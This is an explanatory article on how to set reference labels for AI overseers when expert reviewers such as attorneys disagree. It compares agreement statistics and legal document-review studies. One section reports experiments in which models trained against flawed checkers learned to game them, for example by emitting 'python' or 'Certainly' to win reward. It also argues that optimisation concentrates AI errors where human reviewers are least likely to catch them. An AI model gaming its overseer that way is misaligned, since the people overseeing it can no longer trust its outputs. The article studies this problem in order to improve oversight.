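# What counts as ground truth for AI oversight labels when expert reviewers disagree

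## What oversight labels are and how agreement between reviewers is measured

An AI overseer is a model that judges whether another AI system's output or action is correct, lawful or permitted. Companies build overseers because AI systems produce far more text than people can check. In specialised fields, the standard an overseer applies usually comes from human experts, here called reviewers, who read a sample of cases and give each one a verdict, such as violation or no violation. These verdicts are oversight labels. Developers train the overseer on some of them and test it against others. Experts often give different verdicts on the same case, so someone has to decide what the overseer should learn and which answer should count as correct in the test.

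Suppose a lender runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about loans, and the law forbids misleading statements about what a loan costs. The lender wants an overseer to check each answer before it goes out, so three attorneys each label the same batch of answers. In one, a customer asks about fees, and the assistant replies that there are none up front. That is true, but the loan carries a charge for early repayment. Two attorneys label the answer a violation because it would mislead the customer. The third sees no violation because nothing in the answer is false. This is a contested case, meaning that competent reviewers gave it different labels. The reference label is whichever label the lender ends up treating as correct.

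*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this for the EU's AI Act. It uses 120 generated excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how probable it was that the system complied with a given article of the Act, and ten language models were then scored against the median expert rating. One excerpt, about credit scoring, received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answers 1 gets the largest possible error, even though one of the three experts gave the same answer.

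A team can treat a contested case in three ways. It can adjudicate the case, which means having a senior reviewer decide it or settling it through discussion. It can aggregate the reviewers' labels into one reference label, using either a statistical model or a rule such as majority vote. Or it can train the overseer on the split itself, using a soft label that records the share of reviewers who chose each label (here, two thirds violation).

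### Random and systematic errors

The right treatment depends partly on where the disagreement comes from. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychometrics, in which a label is a measurement with several sources of error. In its basic form, the label that reviewer *i* gives case *j* on occasion *t* is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

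Here μ is the true label, β is error from the difficulty of the case, ρ is the reviewer's steady tendency, and σ is a momentary slip, such as a tired attorney missing a line. Severity is a steady tendency to be stricter or more lenient than colleagues. Two of the six experts in *AIReg-Bench* had pronounced severity tendencies in opposite directions, −0.917 and +0.600.

Adding reviewers affects the three error terms differently. Slips average out, but severity does so only if strict and lenient reviewers happen to balance. Error that belongs to the case remains however many attorneys read it, because they all make the same mistake. Slips are the clearest example of random error, which pushes labels in no consistent direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines systematic error as a consistent and predictable departure from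 what the labels should measure.

Random errors in training labels mostly make training less efficient. If a few loan answers are mislabeled at random, the overseer has no pattern of mistakes to learn, and more cases will outweigh the mistakes. But if all three attorneys habitually overlook early-repayment charges, the overseer learns that answers may omit them, and more labels from the same attorneys reinforce the error.

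The damage grows if the lender then trains the assistant by rewarding answers that pass the overseer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested a controlled version of this by training small language models on arithmetic, using a checker that rewarded correct answers but had errors planted in it. Moderate random errors delayed learning but left final performance about the same. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers written in a certain format had a similar effect, since the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm. When the checker passed anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end, and their performance collapsed to nearly zero. When the word was "Certainly", performance stalled below its normal level. The checker's initial error rate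 did not predict which of these outcomes would occur, and even a very low rate could lead to collapse.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and also concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but that random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. These experiments used automatic checkers and involved no attorneys. The mechanism should still apply to human reviewers, since a system trained against an overseer earns reward for whatever the overseer wrongly accepts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimisation pressure will concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. A blind spot that affects a tiny share of ordinary cases may therefore affect a large share of the cases a trained system produces. UK AISI's *Dodging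 systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raises the same concern about debate, a form of oversight in which AI systems argue before a judge. Asking people often enough overcomes the noise in their answers, but where they are systematically wrong, the protocol has to use different questions.

Errors in test labels distort an overseer's measured accuracy. Suppose an overseer and the binary test labels are each right on 95% of cases. If their errors are independent, the overseer matches the labels on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of cases. This understates the overseer's accuracy, but independent label errors lower every competent overseer's score by the same formula, so with enough cases the ranking of overseers stays the same. If the errors coincide exactly, the measured score is 100%, and if they never coincide, it is 90%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated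 Annotations* (2025) computes similar best and worst cases for medical diagnostic models.

When the same reviewers label both the training set and the test set, some of the overseer's agreement with the test labels probably comes from having learned the reviewers' mistakes, which the test counts as correct. A second, independent source of labels helps to expose this. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a model whose training and test labels came from the same generator. An independent labeller, a language model from a different family, agreed with the test labels on 96.5% of 1,065 items. On the 37 items where they disagreed, the model's answers differed from the original test labels 39.9% of the time, compared with 12.2% on the other items.

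*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates computed against human labels measure agreement with the human, and shows how to recover the true error rates when the human's own are known. The correction assumes that human and model errors are independent given the true label, which is false when the human and the model tend to get the same cases wrong.

### Five measures of agreement

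A team needs to know how much its reviewers agree before it chooses a remedy for disagreement. For two reviewers and a yes-or-no question, every common measure of agreement can be calculated from four counts. Let *a* be the number of cases both flag as violations, *b* the number only the first flags, *c* the number only the second flags, *d* the number both clear, and *N* the total.

Percent agreement is the share of cases with matching labels:

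$$P = \frac{a+d}{N}$$

Two people who labelled at random would also match some of the time, and Cohen's kappa subtracts an estimate of how often. If the first reviewer flags a share $p_1 = (a+b)/N$ of the cases and the second a share $p_2 = (a+c)/N$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

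Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the form for two reviewers and two labels, which in the present notation is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(n-1)(b+c)}{n_0 n_1}$$

where $n = 2N$ is the number of labels, $n_1 = 2a+b+c$ of them say violation and $n_0 = 2d+b+c$ say no violation. In his own small example two people match on six items out of ten, and alpha is only 0.095. Alpha usually lands near kappa. Its advantage is reach, since it takes any number of reviewers, tolerates missing labels, and on a rating scale can count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. With three attorneys one can compute alpha for all of them at once, or average the other measures over the three pairs.

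Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but changes the chance term. With $q = (p_1+p_2)/2$, the average share flagged,

$$AC1 = \frac{P - P_g}{1 - P_g}, \qquad P_g = 2q(1-q)$$

According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa's chance term can range from 0 to 1, although it should never exceed 0.5. The chance term in AC1 stays within that limit.

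The Jaccard overlap leaves out the cases that both reviewers clear. It is the share of all flagged cases that both flagged:

$$J = \frac{a}{a+b+c}$$

All five measures compare reviewers only with one another, not with the law. High agreement is evidence that the labelling process is repeatable. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes repeatability as necessary but not sufficient for good labels. For example, if three attorneys all overlook early-repayment charges, they agree perfectly on that point but are all wrong.

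### When violations are rare

Two attorneys review 100 of the assistant's answers. Both flag the same 5 as violations, both clear 85, and each flags 5 more that the other clears. They agree on 90 answers, so percent agreement is 90%. Each flags 10% of the answers, so kappa's chance term is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Alpha pools the 200 labels, 20 of which are violations, and comes to 1 − (199 × 10) / (180 × 20) = 0.45. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. Jaccard is 5 / 15 = 0.33, because both attorneys flag 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them flags.

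So the same 200 labels give 0.33 or 0.88, depending on the formula. The middle column of the table repeats this example. The columns on either side also have 10 disagreements and differ only in how the 90 matches divide between violations and clearances.

| | Both flag 45, both clear 45 | Both flag 5, both clear 85 | Both flag 0, both clear 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
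| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Kappa and AC1 are nearly equal when violations make up half the cases. They diverge as violations become rarer because their chance terms differ. Two reviewers who each flagged 10% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time, almost always because both cleared an answer, and kappa discounts this agreement as chance. AC1's chance term is 0.18, the rate at which the same two reviewers would disagree. The two terms add up to 1 when both reviewers flag at the same rate, so as violations become rarer, kappa's term rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0.

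The right-hand column is the most worrying because the two attorneys never flag the same answer, yet AC1 is 0.89, slightly higher than in the middle column, where they share five flags. Even in the middle column, when one attorney flags an answer, the other flags it only half the time. Because an overseer's job is to find violations, a low kappa or Jaccard matters more here than a high AC1.

Kappa's own weakness here is that it depends on very few cases. If one attorney changes a single label, so that the two share 6 flags instead of 5, kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.52, while AC1 rises from 0.88 to 0.89. A low kappa based on a handful of violations is a reason to collect more violations before concluding much about the reviewers.

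Verbal scales make the confusion worse. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. They also designed the cut-offs for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using them to interpret AC1.

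### The same gap among expert scientists

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) provide a large real example in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists judge, among other things, whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct. The criticisms came from human-written and AI-written peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms.

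Two scientists judged each of 568 criticisms written by human referees, and they agreed 84.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.81. Most of the criticisms were correct, so "incorrect" was the rare label, as "violation" is for the lender. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between kappa and AC1 to this imbalance. They use AC1 as their main chance-corrected measure and so call the agreement almost perfect. That is too generous if the aim is to catch incorrect criticisms, because the three figures imply that both scientists gave that label to the same criticism only about a dozen times and disagreed on 87 criticisms.

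On 340 criticisms written by AI, percent agreement was 87.6% and AC1 was 0.84, barely above the figures for human-written ones, but kappa was 0.47. These figures imply that both scientists rejected roughly two dozen of the criticisms and split on 42. The scientists were much better at agreeing on which criticisms were wrong when AI had written them, a difference that percent agreement and AC1 alone would not reveal.

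When the labels are closer to balanced, 90% agreement is well above what chance would produce. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people labelled 90 AI responses for violations of a rubric and agreed on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which uses European Court of Human Rights cases, three people judged whether steps of legal reasoning were present. All three gave the same answer 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14 because nearly every step was present. The paper calls the low kappa an artefact of prevalence. This is a fair defence of the labels on the common cases, but it doesn't show whether the three people could agree that a step was missing.

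No single coefficient is safe to report alone when violations are rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa. For two reviewers, publishing the four counts is even simpler, because readers can use them to calculate all five measures and see how many violations both reviewers flagged.

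## How much attorneys disagree when they review the same material

Document review in litigation offers the longest record of attorneys labelling the same material more than once. In a US lawsuit or government investigation, one side can demand documents from the other, and attorneys read emails and files to decide which are "responsive", meaning that they fall within the request. The work resembles the lender's problem in that attorneys apply a written standard and a yes-or-no label to a large volume of text, and positives are rare in most collections. The label means something different, though, because a responsive document need not break any law.

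### Contract attorneys and an expert on the opioid documents

The most recent data come from the law firm Redgrave LLP, where Robert Keeling and colleagues took 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry records. They chose a deliberately difficult test. To count as responsive, a document had to contain evidence bearing on compliance, and merely mentioning opioids or drug promotion was not enough. A team of junior contract attorneys (24 people, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*) labelled all the documents, and a subject matter expert then independently labelled a random 1,000 of them.

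Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the labels. The expert had found 73 responsive documents in the sample. The attorneys had rejected 34% of those, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the attorneys had marked responsive. The Jaccard overlap was 0.322. Together these rates fix the four counts to within a document or so:

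| | Expert: responsive | Expert: not responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys: responsive | 48 | 76 |
| Attorneys: not responsive | 25 | 851 |

Percent agreement is 90%, kappa is 0.44 and AC1 is 0.88. These happen to match the figures for the two hypothetical attorneys who each flagged 10 of 100 loan answers, so the agreement in that example was not unusually low.

The attorneys flagged 124 documents and the expert flagged 73. The attorneys missed a third of the documents the expert flagged, so they weren't simply more inclusive.

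Keeling and colleagues had set out to compare two software tools. Relativity Assisted Learning, or RAL, is a classifier that learns from the attorneys' labels as they work and puts the likeliest documents in front of them next. Relativity's aiR is a generative AI tool that labels each document by following written instructions. With the expert's labels as the truth, aiR found 88% of the responsive documents and RAL found 64%. But the RAL process counted a document only if the attorneys had also marked it responsive, while aiR's selections went straight through. Cormack and Grossman put both tools under the same conditions:

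| Share of the expert's responsive documents found | aiR | RAL |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys filter the tool's selections | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| No filter | 87.7% | 97.2% |

RAL is now ahead in both rows. With the filter in place, no tool could find more than about two thirds of the expert's documents, because the attorneys had rejected 25 of the 73. The original comparison counted that disagreement against RAL but not against aiR.

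RAL's lead without the filter deserves little weight. The 97.2% seems to count every document RAL put before the attorneys, 34,409 of the 45,004, and Cormack and Grossman accept that using RAL this way would probably be disproportionately expensive. They conclude that the two tools are comparable. They also developed the older machine-learning methods that they rate at least as highly as either tool, although the counts in the tables do not depend on that rating.

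The scores depend just as much on using the expert's labels as the reference. RAL's filtered selection contained about 120 of the 1,000 sampled documents, and the attorneys had marked all of them responsive. With the attorneys' labels as the reference, RAL would have found about 97% of the 124 responsive documents with no false positives, and the expert would have found 48, or 39%.

Changing the threshold can also move a reviewer or a tool closer to the expert. aiR's overlap with the expert was 0.275 when its marginal documents counted as responsive, below the attorneys' 0.322, and 0.421 when only its clear ones counted. A classifier trained on just 2,000 of the attorneys' labels reached 0.361, slightly higher than the attorneys themselves, but the sample had 73 responsive documents, so a gap that small may well be due to chance.

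Contract attorneys sometimes mark fewer documents responsive than senior attorneys do. *Beyond the Bar*, by Omrani, Yang and colleagues, describes a live lawsuit in which contract attorneys found only 55% of the documents that senior attorneys considered responsive, while the seniors upheld 91% of the contract attorneys' flags. Those rates imply an overlap of 0.52, well above the figure for the opioid documents. However, the seniors could see the contract attorneys' labels and the output of a GPT-4 tool when they made their decisions, which probably raised the agreement.

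The opioid sample had one expert, who labelled each document once, so it can't show whether a second expert would have agreed with the first or with the attorneys, or how many of the 101 disagreements were slips. An earlier study by Cormack and Grossman gives some idea of how well one expert repeats their own labels. A state archivist judged the same records twice, and the overlap between the two sets of labels was 0.806, 0.642 and 0.602 for three categories of record. In the last category, about four in ten of the records that the archivist flagged at least once were flagged only once. The archivist was not an attorney and the records were different, so subtracting these figures from 0.322 would not give the share of disagreement due to slips. But they suggest that a team should not expect two attorneys to reach an overlap near 1 on material of this kind.

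### Whole review teams compared

Cormack and Grossman list overlaps between professional reviewers from earlier work, ranging from 0.158 to 0.350. The lowest come from *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), which used documents from a real review. When Verizon acquired the telephone company MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents, and 225 attorneys spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million items, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each re-read the same random 5,000 documents without knowing the original labels. The original attorneys had marked 9.8% of these documents responsive, while Team A marked 24% and Team B 29%.

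Team A agreed with the original review on 76% of the documents and Team B on 72%, but the two new teams agreed with each other on only 70%. Jaccard overlap reverses the order, at 0.28 between the new teams and 0.16 between the original review and either team. The original attorneys cleared nine in ten documents, so they shared many clearances with any other reviewer, and these count toward percent agreement but not Jaccard overlap.

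A senior Verizon litigator, also one of the paper's authors, decided the 1,487 documents on which the new teams had disagreed, siding with Team A on 796 and Team B on 691. Even with these decisions included, the new labels had an overlap of only 0.18 with the original ones.

This design compares two whole review efforts. The original attorneys worked sixteen-hour days on a live matter, and Roitblat and colleagues think fatigue and inattention almost certainly affected their labels. They add that few of the 225 attorneys knew much about the business issues when they began. Two attorneys working side by side under the lender's conditions might disagree much less.

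Barnett and Godjevac's *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* reports on a trial with more uniform conditions. A company choosing a review vendor gave the same 28,209 documents to five vendors and a law firm, and later used labels from a second law firm. Each of the seven groups had between 6 and 17 attorneys, who received about three hours of training on the subject and the same written protocol. They labelled each email and its attachments as one unit, which left 12,130 usable units.

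The seven groups each marked between 23% and 54% of the units responsive. They all agreed on 43% of the units, mostly ones that no group had marked responsive. At least one group marked 7,960 units responsive, and all seven marked only 1,063 of those (13%). The company had planned to grade the vendors against the law firms' labels, but it accepted neither firm as the standard and could not pick a winner.

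In Barnett and Godjevac's study, pairs of groups agreed on 66% to 85% of units, with an average of 75%. The published kappas range from 0.34 to 0.70, although for one pair the published kappa is 0.41 while the flagging and agreement rates imply about 0.27. Barnett and Godjevac could not explain why their average agreement was so far above the overlaps of 42% to 49% in an older study by the information scientist Ellen Voorhees. The difference is probably because they used "overlap" to mean percent agreement, while Voorhees meant Jaccard overlap. For their groups A and B, 75% agreement corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 55%.

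Severity alone puts a ceiling on the Jaccard overlap. If one team flags everything that another flags and more besides, the overlap equals the smaller number of flags divided by the larger. Comparing the actual overlap with this ceiling gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement a difference in severity could explain. The published counts yield the following:

| Pair | Share flagged by each | Percent agreement | Kappa | Jaccard overlap | Ceiling from severity |
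|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid documents: contract attorneys and expert | 12% and 7% | 90% | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Merger documents: original review and Team A | 10% and 24% | 76% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Merger documents: original review and Team B | 10% and 29% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Merger documents: Team A and Team B | 24% and 29% | 70% | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Vendor trial: groups A and B | 32% and 54% | 75% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

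Groups A and B in the vendor trial agreed almost as much as their different flag counts allowed. Group B flagged 96% of the units that group A flagged, plus almost 2,900 more. Nearly all of their disagreement could come from drawing the line in different places, which a clearer protocol might fix. The disagreement between the two teams that re-read the merger documents is much harder to fix. They flagged similar numbers of documents, but each shared fewer than half its flags with the other, so asking one team to be a little stricter would have barely improved their agreement.

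### How the choice of sample changes the overlap

The other overlaps between professional reviewers on Cormack and Grossman's list, 0.295 and 0.350, come from TREC, a series of information-retrieval evaluations sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The reviewers were retired analysts, not attorneys. For each of 49 search topics, the person who wrote the topic judged which documents were relevant, and two colleagues then judged a sample of the same documents. Voorhees analysed these labels, and *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) gives Voorhees's overlaps as 0.421 and 0.494 between the topic's author and each colleague, and 0.426 between the colleagues. Because people score no better against one another, Voorhees inferred a practical limit for search systems of about 65% precision at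 65% recall, meaning that 65% of what a system returns is relevant and it finds 65% of the relevant documents.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) attributes the difference between 0.421 and 0.295, which come from the same labels, to how documents were sampled. The colleagues re-read about 91% of the documents that the author had judged relevant, but only about 14% of those the author had judged irrelevant. The sample therefore missed most of the documents that the author judged irrelevant but a colleague would have judged relevant. Scaling the results up to the full pool lowers 0.421 to 0.295 and 0.494 to 0.350.

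TREC's Legal Track, which used simulated requests for documents, shows how large this effect can be. Law students did most of its labelling in 2008. According to Roitblat and colleagues, for each repeated topic the 2008 reviewers re-read ten documents that earlier reviewers had judged relevant and ten that they had judged irrelevant. They marked 58% of the first group relevant and 18% of the second. The overlap on this evenly split sample is 0.49. If the earlier reviewers had flagged only one document in ten, the same two rates would give an overlap of 0.22, because the 18% would apply to nine times as many documents as the 58%. A lender that asks a second attorney to check mainly the answers the first attorney flagged will overestimate agreement in the same way. It should double-label a random sample or weight the results back to the full collection.

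Comparisons between systems can hold even when reviewers' labels overlap little. When Voorhees ranked TREC's search systems by different reviewers' labels, the orders were nearly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.938. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cautions that disagreement may affect comparisons more when people contribute heavily to the output, including by training a classifier. RAL fits that description because it learned from the attorneys and then passed through their filter. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) is motivated by the concern that developers who tune successive models against a single set of official labels may end up fitting one reviewer's preferences.

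### Legal labels closer to AI oversight

Marino and colleagues collected ratings of compliance with the EU AI Act for *AIReg-Bench*. Rating compliance is closer to what an AI overseer has to do than deciding whether a document is responsive. All six reviewers had legal training and listed regulation among their specialisms, but they were a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, so the results do not describe attorneys alone. They attended a training session before rating the excerpts.

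Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the variation came from the two reviewers, one strict and one lenient, who would differ by about a point and a half on the average excerpt. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786, though Marino and colleagues kept all the ratings for their analysis. Dropping the most extreme reviewers after seeing the results nearly always raises agreement, so some of this rise is expected. But it is large enough to suggest that a good part of the apparent disagreement about the law was a consistent difference in strictness.

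Other disagreement had more to do with the case. The spread was widest, on average, for Article 10, on data governance, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The credit-scoring excerpt that received 1, 5 and 5 concerned Article 9, on risk management. A four-point gap is far larger than the reviewers' usual tendencies would produce, so someone either missed something in the excerpt or read the article differently. The ratings alone don't show which, but the reviewers also wrote a justification for each rating, and a team in the lender's position would do well to collect justifications too.

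Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten language models that Marino and colleagues tested, reached a weighted kappa of 0.863 with the median of the three expert ratings. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and the quadratic version used here counts an error of four points sixteen times as much as an error of one. The model was within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. These results don't show that the model agrees with the experts better than they agree with one another, even though the experts' own kappa was only 0.651. Taking the median of three ratings removes most of the effect of one unusually strict or lenient reviewer, so the median is easier to match than a single colleague's ratings. A fair comparison would also measure the experts against a median rating.

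The excerpts may also affect how much reviewers agree. A language model wrote them and was instructed to make a third of them compliant and the rest non-compliant. Real documentation might contain fewer and less obvious violations, and reviewers could find it harder to agree on.

### Contracts and legal work product

Senior lawyers can agree with each other less than junior lawyers do. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) had three groups check ten procurement contracts against a set of standards. Agreement was 0.719 among the senior lawyers, 0.765 among the junior lawyers and a perfect 1.0 among the outsourced reviewers. The reference labels were the majority answers of the senior lawyers, the group that agreed least. The outsourced reviewers scored 0.87 against those labels on a measure that combines precision and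 recall, so some of the answers they all gave differed from the senior majority's.

Ten contracts are too few to show that experience makes lawyers disagree, and 0.719 and 0.765 are close together. The statistic is also a poor fit. Martin and colleagues, who worked for the legal software company Onit, used Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's despite the name. In its standardised form, for *k* reviewers whose labels have an average correlation of *r*, it is

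$$\alpha_C = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of reviewers, even when they agree no better. With an average correlation of 0.46, alpha is 0.72 for three reviewers and 0.91 for twelve. This may be why alpha was 0.923 for all participants together, higher than for either the senior or the junior lawyers. Alpha also doesn't reflect differences in severity on a rating scale, because a reviewer who always gives one point more than a colleague still correlates perfectly with that colleague.

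In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience evaluated work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced for 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or analysing a court's order. The model wrote each piece at three levels of quality, described in its instructions as excellent, good and intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs and chose the better of each pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

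Yang and colleagues had planted the quality differences, so they could compare the lawyers' judgments with the intended order as well as with each other. The pooled preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with that order, compared with 0.150 for the pooled rubric scores. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. The low correlation for rubric scores may be partly due to these particular rubrics. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different quality levels on single criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, so most criteria gave the lawyers no way to record a difference.

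Individual preferences were much less reliable than the pooled ones. The lawyers chose the output with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and they agreed with the majority of the other lawyers who compared the same two quality levels on the same task 66.2% of the time. Choosing at random would give about 50% on each measure.

The study provides little evidence of how often two attorneys disagree about the same output. Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions at every quality level so that no single text would sway the results, which meant that two lawyers rarely saw the same one. Only 206 rubric assessments and 3 comparisons overlapped, and reliability on the overlapping rubric assessments was 0.442. The 66.2% figure therefore reflects both disagreement between lawyers and differences between texts. The lawyers also judged quality, which is a looser question than whether an answer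 breaks a rule.

None of these studies had several practising attorneys judge whether the same AI outputs contained violations, and the levels of disagreement they found vary too widely to give the lender an estimate for its three attorneys. The lender would have to give all three the same random sample of answers and count how often their verdicts differ.

High agreement among attorneys could come from a shared habit, such as favouring longer work. In the original *JudgmentBench* comparisons, the output intended to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the weaker output with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's share of the preferences fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, about two thirds of the excellent outputs'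 original advantage over chance was associated with length. This does not prove a bias, because longer legal work may cover more of the relevant points and the rewritten outputs may have been better in other ways. But if lawyers do favour length for its own sake, the overseer will learn that preference from their labels.

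## Deciding what a label should be true to and whether a split is a mistake

Before the lender can say which attorney labelled the early-repayment answer correctly, it has to decide what a label should be true to. It has four options: a fact that someone can check, the ruling of an authority, the careful application of a written standard, or the spread of opinion among competent attorneys. The same answer can deserve different labels under each. For example, the assistant's answer about fees breaks a policy that requires every charge to be mentioned, might still pass in court, and is a violation according to two out of three attorneys.

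### Four things a label can be true to

Facts are the easiest thing for a label to be true to. The loan contract either contains an early-repayment charge or it doesn't, so a label that rests on a mistake about this is wrong, and anyone with the contract can correct it. Researchers sometimes create the fact themselves. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) labels a legal passage's original citation as on point and a deliberately corrupted one as not on point, and checks these labels against the judgments of three legal analysts on a small sample. These labels are wrong if the original citation never supported the passage or the substitute happens to support it. Other facts become known too late to be useful. The lender may learn that an answer misled customers only when they complain, possibly years later.

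A ruling works differently, because the authority's decision makes the label correct. In US litigation, a senior attorney certifies to the court that the client has handed over the right documents, and junior attorneys follow that attorney's view of which documents are responsive. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, concludes that a reviewer who disagrees with the senior attorney is therefore in error, whatever the reviewer's reasons. Only the authority, or a higher one, can correct such a label. The lender's head of compliance might have this authority over the lender's own policy, but on the law they can only predict what a court or regulator would decide. No court has ruled on most loan answers, and when courts do rule, the judges may disagree, as human rights judges often do.

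Without a ruling, a team can fall back on a written standard. A label is then wrong if it conflicts with the text, and any careful reader can correct it by pointing to the relevant passage. This fails when the text does not settle the case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described legal concepts as having a core of settled meaning and a penumbra where their application is uncertain. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) draws on this idea to explain why legal experts disagreed about whether passages in French court decisions applied an article of the Civil Code without naming it. A court can say in a line that an article plainly applies, but when this is doubtful it has to work through the facts first, and the sentence that applies the article is then easy to mistake for a description of those facts.

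If the target is the spread of competent opinion, one attorney's minority label isn't wrong. The team can still misreport the spread if it asks too few people or chooses them all from one school of thought, and asking a broader panel corrects this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) defends this target for safety tests of mental-health AI, where it attributes expert disagreement to different clinical philosophies that averaging cannot reconcile.

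This approach fails when the panel is incompetent at the task, and professional standing does not guarantee competence. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, showed 25 printed letter T's to eleven well-known figures in e-discovery, mostly lawyers and judges, and asked which T's were taller than they were wide. Height and width always differed by more than 5%, so a ruler would have settled every case, but the players couldn't use one. They produced nine different sets of answers. Their published choices and scores imply that nine T's were taller than wide, and that a majority vote would have found only six of them. Three of the eleven players correctly marked one of the T's that the majority missed. A soft label would give that T a 27% probability of being taller than wide, which matches the players' votes but is wrong about the T.

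### Who constructs the ground truth

Choosing the target is only the first of many choices. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction and that different choices would have produced a different one. One of their examples is a popular dataset that labels mushrooms with a seemingly plain fact, whether they are edible or poisonous. The labels come from a field guide, and the dataset puts mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class without recording which ones they were. That rule is sensible for someone picking mushrooms, but when the labels are used to test a model, they penalise it for recognising that one of the unknown mushrooms is safe. The lender would create the same problem if it labelled every unclear answer a "violation" and didn't record which ones were unclear.

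The choice of categories also affects measured accuracy. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the investigators regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what it is for, such as choosing a landing site. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing a model's results on each. The lender could score its overseer once against the written policy and once against the compliance head's rulings.

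Högberg and colleagues also reject the idea that experts are oracles or neutral sensors, because medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments. But a label can still be wrong after people have made all these choices. For example, someone chose the field guide, but a person who copies "edible" from an entry that says "poisonous" has still made a mistake.

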